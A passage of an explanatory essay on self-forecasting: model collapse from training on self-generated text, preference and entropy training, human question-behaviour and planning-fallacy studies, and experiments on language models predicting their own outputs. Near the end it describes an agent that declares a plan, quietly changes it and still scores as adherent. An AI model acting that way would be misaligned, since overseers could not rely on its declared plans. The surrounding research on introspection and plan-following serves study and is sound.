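| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new documents by the model | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0 |
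| Nine by the model and one new human document | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| All earlier documents plus ten new ones by the model | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.234 |

One human-written document in ten is enough to keep pulling p back towards the human share. When old documents stay in the training set, nothing pulls p back, but each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so p changes less each time and its total change stays small.

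### Model collapse in experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on repeated training, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every 64-token passage of the articles with 64 tokens of its own, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, with five runs for each setting.

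Each model was measured by its perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The models trained for five passes through the data in one setting and ten in the other, so the 10% may not account for the whole difference.

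Later generations wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, which fits a loss of variety, but also some text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Neither drift nor entropy minimization alone predicts such improbable text, because both make a model repeat what it already writes. Shumailov and colleagues attribute it to imperfect learning, in which each model adds errors that the next one copies.

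They also favoured probable text by writing with beam search instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search keeps several promising continuations at each step (five in this case) and ends with one of the most probable. The zero-gradient result doesn't apply to such text, because the documents no longer appear with the probabilities the model gave them.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, measured how much this matters by varying the temperature. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model trained either on stories generated by its predecessor alone or on those stories plus all the earlier training data. These are the results for their smallest model, a nine-million-parameter GPT-2. The loss is the log loss per token on real stories.

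| Stories for the next model | Temperature | Loss, 1st model | Loss, 4th model | Loss, 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the earlier ones | 1 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replace the earlier ones | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Join the earlier ones | 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not given |
| Join the earlier ones | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not given |

The damage at a temperature of 0.3 matches the factory example. A model that assigns closure a probability of 0.7 recommends it 94% of the time at that temperature. A successor that learns this frequency and writes at the same temperature recommends closure more than 99.9% of the time. Each round pushes the model in the same direction, whereas drift moves it at random.

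Keeping the old stories prevented the damage at both temperatures. The larger training set doesn't fully explain this, because the fourth model's loss still rose to 2.18 when an equally large set of new machine-written stories replaced the old ones. The paper also proves that, for a simple linear model, error has an upper limit when data accumulate but grows without limit when each round replaces them. As in the two-document example, the i-th round of accumulation adds an error proportional to 1/i², and the sum of these terms is finite. The "real" data in this experiment were also machine-written, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The models were therefore protected by a fixed set of text that neither they nor their predecessors had written, and it didn't have to come from humans.

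Accumulation protects some kinds of models better than others. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. Even when the old photographs stayed in the data, error rose slowly and later models stopped producing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse severely. Developers may also train on a sample of the accumulated data instead of all of it. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), test loss then seems to level off, though nobody had proved that it must.

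A review, *Context Collapse* (2026), reports a more alarming theoretical result, that training data can stop a model from improving even if as little as 0.1% of it is machine-written. This is compatible with the findings on accumulation, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without each generation being worse than the last. *Model non-collapse* (2025) notes that researchers haven't agreed on a precise definition of collapse. Even so, it is fairly clear that the danger for an author that trains on its own reports comes from discarding outside text and from writing at settings that favour probable words, both of which a company can avoid.

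### Keeping the texts that people like

Companies usually train a model on only the better of its outputs, which selects for the kinds of document they keep more often. If a manager keeps 60% of the model's short reports and 40% of its long ones, each round of retraining on what she kept multiplies the odds of a short report by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. From even odds, short reports make up 88% of the output after five rounds and 98% after ten, provided the samples are large enough for drift to be negligible. Even if only 1% of reports were short at first, they would be in the majority after twelve rounds. A mild preference for short reports can therefore nearly eliminate long ones, even if the manager never intended that.

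The training rule is the same one that had zero expected gradient, now applied to a filtered file. Each step still only fits the model to text, but the model gets better at producing whatever the filter selects for. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) state the general result in the title of their paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), shows it in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Airplanes were the preferred class, and the model generated more and more of them as retraining went on. The same experiment included curators who deliberately picked the wrong images. Adding real pictures brought the output closer to the real mixture of classes, but a limited number of them wasn't enough to counteract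 these curators.

A filter can also favour predictability. A manager who dislikes wrong forecasts might keep only the reports that matched the system's plan. With the figures from the scoring example, she would keep 99% of the boilerplate and 60% of the careful reports, so each round would multiply the odds of boilerplate by 1.65. After ten rounds, more than 99% of the reports would be boilerplate. The system would have learned to write whatever was easiest to forecast, even though it learns only to predict text and its training never treats its forecasts as having effects.

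Mixing in reference documents limits selection as well as drift. If a fifth of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of short and long reports, the share of short reports settles at 76% instead of approaching 100%. The limit depends on what the collection contains and how much of the training data it makes up, so whoever chooses the collection partly decides what the model will write.

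People's preferences may also change as they get used to what a model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that when models train only on outputs that such people select, whichever item had an early advantage eventually replaces all the others. With a large enough share of reference data, the system instead reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. If managers come to think that a proper report looks like the ones they usually receive, a format that happened to be common in the first few months could become the format of every later report, unless enough outside examples remain in the training data.

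### Training for confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also deliberately trained language models to reduce the entropy of their own output, usually on problems with a single right answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, without access to the correct answers. Scores improved for several families of models on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that a few steps of training on a single problem, without its answer, matched or beat reinforcement learning with large sets of graded problems.

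These results are possible because the training starts from a model that already knows a good deal and reinforces whatever that model finds most likely. Low entropy alone would not explain them, since a model could repeat any text with certainty. In a made-up example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of problems. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer 0.2 and one wrong answer 0.6. If it draws answers at random from these probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% of the time. If training makes its most likely answer certain, it is right 70% of the time. It has learned no new mathematics, and it now never solves the other 30% of problems, which it used to solve one time in five.

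*One-shot Entropy Minimization* similarly attributes the gains to reorganizing what the model knows rather than to new information. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found the largest improvements in models specialized for mathematics, which started with scores near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. Some of their improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

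*Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) describes EM-INF, a method that improves results even without training, by lowering entropy while the model writes. With it, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. All three were older models, so the comparison is better evidence of how much ability ordinary sampling can leave unused than of the limits of current systems.

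The method depends on the most likely answer usually being right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, where the answer normally appears. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines when entropy tracks correctness more generally. These papers report gains far more often than failures, but the made-up model illustrates how the method could fail. Before training, it gave its most likely answer a probability of 0.6, and that answer was right 70% of the time, so the model was slightly underconfident. After training, it gives that answer a probability of 1, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Its log loss is now zero on its own answers and infinite on the correct ones. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* mentions work on "entropy collapse" in reinforcement learning, where a model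 loses so much variety that it stops exploring other solutions.

Entropy training is less suitable for a factory report than for a mathematics problem, because many different reports could be good and there is no answer key. The training would make the system settle on one recommendation and one way of arguing for it. If the manager then asked on Monday how likely the report was to recommend closure, the system could answer 0.99 and be right on Friday. She would learn a lot about the report from that answer, but before the training the same system might have said 0.6 based on the same accounts.

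## Experiments on people who forecast what they will do or write

Forecasting their own behaviour may change what people do next, even though nobody retrains them to be easier to forecast, as developers can retrain a language model. The psychologist Steven Sherman tested this effect in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). One of his three experiments concerned an essay in favour of banning opposite-sex visitors from student dormitories.

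Yamaguchi (山口, 2007), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, reports an experiment in which 17 female students forecast whether they would write such an essay if asked, whatever their own opinion. Five (29%) said yes. Two weeks later, a second experimenter, who pretended to be unconnected with the first, asked 15 of the 17 to write it, and five (33%) agreed. Another 21 students had made no forecast and had heard only that such a request might come. Fourteen of them (67%) agreed.

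The students' forecasts nearly matched their own behavior but were badly wrong about students who hadn't made forecasts. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. Anyone who studied only the students who made forecasts would have concluded that students know themselves well.

The match was close for individuals too. All four students who had said yes agreed to write the essay, and only one of the eleven who had said no did, so 14 of the 15 forecasts were correct. Yamaguchi calculates how accurate the forecasts could have been if forecasting had no effect. If 29% say they will write the essay and 67% would in fact agree, at least 37% must say no and then agree, so at most 63% of the forecasts can be right. The highest possible correlation between forecast and act is then 0.46, and the observed one was 0.85. Yamaguchi concludes that the forecasts were accurate partly because the students had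 made them.

The experiment was small, and it is only indirect evidence about the content of a document because Sherman counted who agreed to write, not what they wrote. Using a second experimenter does rule out the explanation that the students wanted to look consistent to the person who had heard their forecast. An audience may still matter when people make the forecast. Yamaguchi asked students whether they would attend the following week's class, using an anonymous questionnaire, a signed one and an interview, and found self-erasing errors only after the interview.

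### The question-behaviour effect

Psychologists now call the influence of such questions on conduct the question-behaviour effect. A simple model makes the experiments comparable. Let b be the probability that a person would act if she made no forecast, and suppose that a forecast of q moves her a fraction a of the way from b to q:

f(q) = b + a(q − b).

If a is 0, the response function is constant, and if a is 1, f(q) = q. When a is the same for everybody, the same equation holds for group averages. One can then estimate a by taking the difference in conduct between people who made forecasts and people who made none, and dividing it by the difference between the forecasts and the conduct of people who made none. For the essay, the estimate is (67 − 33) / (67 − 29), or 0.89.

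*Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) collected the early experiments, including unpublished ones. The table lists them by size and adds the estimate of *a*.

| What people forecast | People | Did it without forecasting | Forecast that they would | Did it after forecasting | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% | 0.89 |
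| Registering to vote, 1984 | 46 | 9% | 71% | 21% | 0.19 |
| Singing the US national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% | 1.08 |
| Voting for president, 1984 | 56 | 62% | 100% | 87% | 0.66 |
| Not cheating on a take-home quiz | 81 | 29% | 59% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Collecting for a cancer charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Using a health club within a week | 142 | 7% | 61% | 14% | 0.13 |
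| Voting in a local primary, 1987 | 346 | 35% | 83% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Pledging money to a college | 390 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 0.00 |
| Voting in a Senate race, 1986 | 1,139 | 87% | 100% | 86% | −0.08 |

Five of the six experiments with fewer than a hundred people give a value of a above 0.6, and all four larger ones give a value below 0.2. Spangenberg and Greenwald explain two of the failures separately. They think turnout in the Senate race was already too high to rise much, and that the college's former students felt the question was an attempt to manipulate them. The first explanation is only partly convincing, because 13% of the people who made no forecast didn't vote, so turnout had some room to rise. Everyone who made a forecast said they would vote, but turnout among them was no higher. The table fits at least as well with the more ordinary explanation that small experiments produce erratic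 results and researchers hear mostly about the striking ones.

Among the small experiments, the one on the 1984 presidential election gives the cleanest test, because all 32 students asked for a forecast said they would vote. Random assignment therefore determined, in effect, what students forecast as well as who made a forecast. In the essay experiment, students assigned to make a forecast chose what to forecast, so those who said yes may have been more willing from the start. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, acknowledge that their election result falls short of the usual standard of significance under a stricter version of the statistical test. Their callers also asked the forecasters for their most important reason for voting, and thinking of a reason might have led some of them to vote.

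*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) later combined 116 comparisons covering about 55,000 people. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it first, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 61%. But small studies with large effects were over-represented. Wood and colleagues corrected for this with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back. It added 18, which reduced the effect to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.21. That would raise the share from 50% to about 57%. The difference in Sherman's essay experiment is about 0.76 on the same scale, five times the corrected effect.

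Later trials found even smaller effects. Across 43 comparisons of health-related behavior, with more than 104,000 people, the average effect was 0.06, enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 53%. Two large trials with registered protocols, one on bowel cancer screening and the other on organ donation, found no effect.

The wording of the question may matter. Before correcting for missing studies, Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 when people predicted what they would do and 0.12 when they stated what they intended to do. A prediction might commit a person to more than an intention does, but the two figures come mostly from different studies of different acts, and only 15 comparisons used intention questions alone. It is also unclear why forecasting changes behavior. Sherman thought that people who imagine an act form a mental script and reuse it when the occasion comes. Others have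 suggested that people dislike falling short of a standard they have just endorsed. Wood and colleagues tested these and other explanations indirectly and found little support for any.

Forecasting can also influence individuals without changing the group average. Suppose each of a hundred consultants is equally likely to recommend closing a plant or keeping it open. Half forecast that they will recommend closing it, half forecast that they will recommend keeping it open, and all of them then recommend what they forecast. Every response function is f(q) = q, yet 50% recommend closure, the same share as without forecasting. Yamaguchi points out that comparing group rates can't detect this kind of influence. The problem is smaller for voting or charity, where most people's errors lean towards the respectable answer, than for recommendations where neither answer is more respectable.

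### Theses that ran late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied forecasts about a much longer piece of writing, the honours thesis. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in the last semester of their thesis course and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit the thesis. They also asked each student for the date if everything went as well as it could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

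| Forecast | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, and that figure is too low because it leaves out four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

A student who cared only about being right could easily have named a date several months away and held the finished thesis back until then. Most students instead named a date they would have to work to meet, and missed it. Some may have misjudged the work, and others may have failed to carry out a sensible plan. Anscombe distinguished these two kinds of mistake.

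Students who forecast longer times still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have added three weeks to each date and planned reasonably well. Asking students for a worst-case forecast made the average forecast more realistic, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because some forecast dates were now too late.

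Buehler and colleagues trace the bias to how people forecast. When they asked people to think aloud, most described how they would do the task and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken. The bias disappeared in a group told to connect past experience with the present forecast. In another study, observers who forecast when someone else would finish relied more on that person's past and overestimated the time. This complicates Hájek's claim that a person making a choice has better evidence about it than onlookers do, because she may have that evidence and not use it.

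According to *Backward planning*, researchers have found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. But *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reports that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. The three-week delay therefore shouldn't be read as a standard correction for authors.

The thesis study measures how accurate the forecasts were, but it can't measure whether they influenced the students, because every student made one. A student who forecast 34 days and took 55 might have taken 70 without being asked for a forecast. Sherman's design can detect such an effect because it includes people who made no forecast. The forecasts may have changed when students finished, but the late theses show that any effect was too small to make the forecasts accurate.

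### Changing the forecast to see what follows

Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, came closer to measuring a response function directly. In four experiments they used anchoring, in which a starting value pulls people's estimates towards it, to lead some people to forecast an early finish and others a late one. They recorded when people started or finished the task. This is nearly the intervention do(F), although the starting value might also have affected the work other than through the forecast.

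The induced forecasts affected completion times for tasks done in a single continuous session, but not for tasks that took several sessions. *Finishing on time* concludes that a forecast helps people get started but loses its influence over the course of a long project with many stages. By this account, a forecast that a one-page memo will be ready by noon may well hurry its author, while a forecast about a thesis, or a factory report that takes a week of interviews, has much less effect on the finishing date.

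In these experiments, human authors' response functions fall between a constant and f(q) = q, and in the larger experiments they are nearer the constant. In the model above, when 0 ≤ a < 1, the only correct forecast is b, the probability that the person would have acted without forecasting. For example, an author might keep a report under ten pages 35% of the time without forecasting, and respond to forecasts as weakly as voters did in the 1987 primary, where a was 0.19. If this author forecasts an 83% chance of a short report, the actual chance rises to 44%, which is nine percentage points above 35% but still 39 below the forecast. To forecast correctly, the author has to learn the 35% figure, most likely from the same old reports that a colleague would consult.

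Such a weak response also limits how much an author can improve their score by steering. Under squared error, this author's best forecast is about 0.30, rather than 0 or 1 as in the editor example. With that forecast, the report stays under ten pages 34% of the time.

The value of 0.19 comes from one election, and a figure for a whole group is weak evidence of how any one author responds. Experimenters can have a language model write the same report twice, once after making a forecast and once without making one, which is impossible with a person.

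## Experiments on whether language models can foretell their own text

A language model can forecast a document in one session and write it in another that doesn't include the forecast, so the forecast can't affect the text. If both happen in the same session, the model can see its forecast as it writes, and the forecast may influence the text. Most experiments use separate sessions, so they measure how well a model predicts what it would have written anyway.

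### Predicting short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models to predict properties of the answers they would give to a prompt. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second letter will be "u". The researchers also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, and they compared its prediction with what it wrote when given the prompt in a separate session.

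Without training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Because any model might learn GPT-4o's habits from so many examples, they also trained Llama 3.1 70B on GPT-4o's answers, but it predicted them only 36.6% of the time. In the reverse test, Llama predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap.

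Training could also have made the models easier to predict, just as an author becomes easier to predict when switching to boilerplate. To rule this out, Binder and colleagues used test prompts whose answers were about as varied after training as before, and the advantage remained. In another test, they changed how GPT-4o answered by training it further on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any predictions about the new answers. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

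Training also brought the models' predicted probabilities closer to how often they gave each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o's gap in predicting Llama was 21.3. The training examples contained only Llama's most likely answers, so they gave no direct information about how often it would give others.

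These results concern answers of a few words at most, and even there GPT-4o predicted the third word of its output no better than always guessing the most common answer would. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its own answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

### Whether the author knows more than an onlooker

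*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, discusses an objection to the 2024 result, based on other researchers' finding that models predict each other better the more alike they are, with no further advantage for a model that predicts itself. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves best and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but denies that it shows any awareness of their own processing.

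This dispute matters less to a manager who wants a forecast than to someone studying introspection. A copy of the system running in another session has the same parameters, so whatever helps the system predict itself helps the copy just as much. The company could therefore get the forecast from a copy that isn't writing the report.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and $\pi$*, found a similar advantage without special training. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to name a word, such as the second or third, of the answer it was about to give, and scores ranged from 38% to 60%. These scores are hard to compare with Binder and colleagues' results because the paper describes the word as one of the first ten in one place and one of the first three in another.

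Another of their tasks was closer to forecasting a recommendation. A model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times, which showed how often it chose each option. It then had to predict its choice without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of foresight. But being asked for a prediction may instead have made the model weigh the dilemma more carefully, which is how Liu and Price think people answer questions about what they will do. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a different model, Qwen3-32B, fits that explanation. When they asked it for a prediction, it drew on more of the dilemma's text, and they conjecture that this produced a broader analysis.

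Evidence that models know themselves is weaker for general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when they had only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they had their own measured history, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their behaviour better than they did from the same history (0.28 against 0.19). The models also did no better with their own history than with another model's.

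*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the 2024 design with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained each model to judge claims about how its own answers would change if the prompt were different, and trained the other model on the same claims. Training greatly improved the judgments, but the other model did as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that predictors did better when given a model's explanation of its own behaviour than when given explanations by other models, including stronger ones. However, the other explainers came from different model families, so similarity could again account for some of the difference.

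A self-prediction advantage therefore seems most likely for the next few words of a large model's answer. There is much less evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its general habits, and a manager who asks what Friday's report will recommend relies mostly on that kind of prediction.

### Longer answers

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, and the length of a response. On all three tasks, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by computing its answer internally and then extracting the property it was asked about. This could work for a one-word answer, but a model can't compute a whole story in the single step before it replies.

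Researchers have studied length more than any other feature of longer answers, because companies save computing time by processing answers of similar length together. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, to predict the number of words in its answers. When it predicted and answered in separate sessions, training reduced its average error from 193 words to 63. They also trained LLaMA-7B, the model Vicuna was built from, to predict Vicuna's answer lengths. When both models used the same method, which added a special token for length, LLaMA's error was 81 words and Vicuna's was 84. Vicuna did better only with other methods.

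Much of a text's length can be predicted from the request, without access to the model that will write it. For example, a question about the capital of France gets a shorter answer than one about the French Revolution. *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction* (2024) used a separate predictor to predict which of five length classes an answer would fall into. It chose the right class 61.5% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

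### Looking for a plan inside the model

A model may internally represent a feature of its upcoming answer even if it can't predict that feature in words. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network, to predict properties of the answer from these numbers.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of models with about seven or eight billion parameters, taken before the models began writing their answers. The probes predicted an answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematics solution, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after writing an explanation. They beat chance on all four, even on datasets they had not been trained on.

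The models' own statements were far less accurate. When Dong and colleagues asked for the length of an answer in advance, base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, gave numbers almost uncorrelated with the true lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. The question may have been unnecessarily hard, because it asked for a length in tokens, and Zheng and colleagues had found that models estimate word counts better. But the gap suggests that a model's hidden state can contain the relevant information even when its stated forecast is poor.

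Such information may not amount to a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict without planning anything. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write earlier text that suits the word.

They repeated the animal experiment to test whether the hidden state controlled the choice of animal. Their probe of Llama-3 8B scored 0.6 to 0.7 on most layers, where random guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25. They then replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with the state from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the new stories, and most still had the original animal. The model still had access to the story's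 opening sentence, so it could have chosen the animal when it got to the point of naming one. The information the probe found predicted the choice but mostly didn't determine it.

The evidence for length is stronger. *How Much is Left?* (2026) also predicted the number of remaining tokens from hidden states. Shifting those states along the direction its probe had found changed the length of the answers. The probe's estimate jumped when the model wrote a word such as "Wait", which signals that it is about to reconsider. A model can therefore represent how much it has left to write and revise that estimate in response to its own text. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) found that hidden states gave better length predictions than separate predictors, so they seem to contain information about length that an outside predictor can't infer from the request.

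DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises many positions of a text at once, so early versions of an answer's ending can be read directly as forecasts of the final text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model estimated an answer's length accurately before it had settled on the words. On a problem about square numbers, it first gave the answer 9 with moderate confidence. Filling in the reasoning then led it to correct the answer to 8, with high confidence.

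### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, described in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026). Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features (patterns in the hidden state that correspond to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

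The Anthropic researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and later work on open models suggests that such planning depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme word from the line break and from the first position after it. In the Gemma-3 family, the probes were more accurate at the line break, by 0.11 in a model with one billion parameters and by 0.38 in one with 27 billion.

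Jacopin tried to reproduce the effect in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature at the line break usually made the next line start with the chosen word, but didn't change the rhyme. He then replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with that of a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This test would have detected a plan at the line break however the model represented it, so it is good evidence that these small models don't have one there. Jacopin says the result doesn't refute the finding about Claude, a far larger model.

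Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". A 14-billion-parameter model usually chose the right article, and switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. This is planning by their definition, but only one word ahead.

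Whole lines of verse were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of couplets, and replacing the features for one rhyme sound with those for another made it produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new sound no better than before. Usually, the model wrote most of the line without preparing for the rhyme, then took the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

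Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model would have written "a" where the human text has "an", training supplies the "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output might create more pressure to plan. If so, results from models trained mainly on human text could understate how much models with more reinforcement learning plan. But even the clearest results so far concern a line of verse, and they provide little evidence about whether a model has chosen a factory report's recommendation before writing page one.

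### Words the model didn't choose

Lindsey's study also tested whether models can distinguish words they meant to write from words someone else inserted. The experimenter adds an out-of-place word to the transcript as though the model had written it. According to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party collection of research summaries, the model denies that it meant to write the word, but accepts the word as its own if the experimenter also injects the matching concept into its hidden state. The visible text is the same in both cases, so the model's answer must depend partly on its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models have some ability to recall earlier internal states, but stresses that this ability is unreliable.

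This resembles Anscombe's shopper checking his margarine against his list. But the model can detect only that its earlier state didn't favour the word, not that the word was inserted. If the program drew the same unlikely word by chance, the model would have the same grounds for disowning it. The test therefore gives some evidence that models can compare a word with what they were about to write, but only after the word is in the text.

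### When the model can read its forecast

Zheng and colleagues compared the two designs. They gave chat models 175 instructions and told each model to estimate the number of words in its answer before writing it. In the first design, the model wrote its answer directly below the estimate. In the second, they kept only the estimate and compared it with an answer to the original instruction, which didn't mention forecasting.

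The model used for people's conduct gives a rough measure of the difference. In that model, a forecast of q moves the outcome a fraction a of the way from b, its value without the forecast, to q. If b and q are word counts, the error is |q − b| in separate sessions and (1 − a)|q − b| in the same session, so a is one minus the ratio of the same-session error to the separate-session error.

| Model | Average error, same session (words) | Average error, separate sessions (words) | a |
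|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Bard | 70 | 130 | 0.46 |
| HuggingChat-30B | 77 | 113 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 | −0.02 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 looks like an excellent forecaster in the first column and a poor one in the second because most of its accuracy came from writing to fit its own estimates. Zheng and colleagues observed that the two Vicuna models almost ignored their estimates, which is consistent with the values near zero.

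These values of a are approximate. Asking a model to forecast might make it write shorter answers regardless of the number it gives, and shorter answers tend to have smaller errors when measured in words. The models date from 2023, and the instructions were everyday requests rather than requests for long reports. Still, the pattern across models is hard to explain unless the larger ones adjusted the length of their answers to match their estimates.

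Models follow length targets less closely when writing longer texts. *LongEval* (2025) asked models for texts of 100 to 32,000 words and scored their length accuracy out of 1. Most models got the full score below 400 words, but most scored under 0.4 above 4,000. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), prompting models to plan a summary before writing it brought the length closer to the target and improved some aspects of quality.

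*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) used 360 prompts to measure how closely each chapter of a machine-written book followed its plan. The average was 73.1% for the first chapter and tended to fall in later ones, which the paper considers too low for reliable books. The decline resembles the finding that people's forecasts have less influence as a long project goes on, although a model can still have the plan in its context when a person would have forgotten it. The score doesn't show how much the plan influenced the text, because a chapter written without the plan might also have included some of the same content.

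Whether an agent has followed its plan also depends on which version of the plan is used. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores software agents from 0 to 3 on how many of their declared steps they complete. If an agent openly revises its plan, its remaining steps are scored against the new version. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an agent is orderly, but it is too lenient for testing a forecast. An author that predicts on Monday that its report will recommend closing a plant, announces a change of plan on Thursday, and recommends keeping the plant open on Friday would get full marks for adherence.

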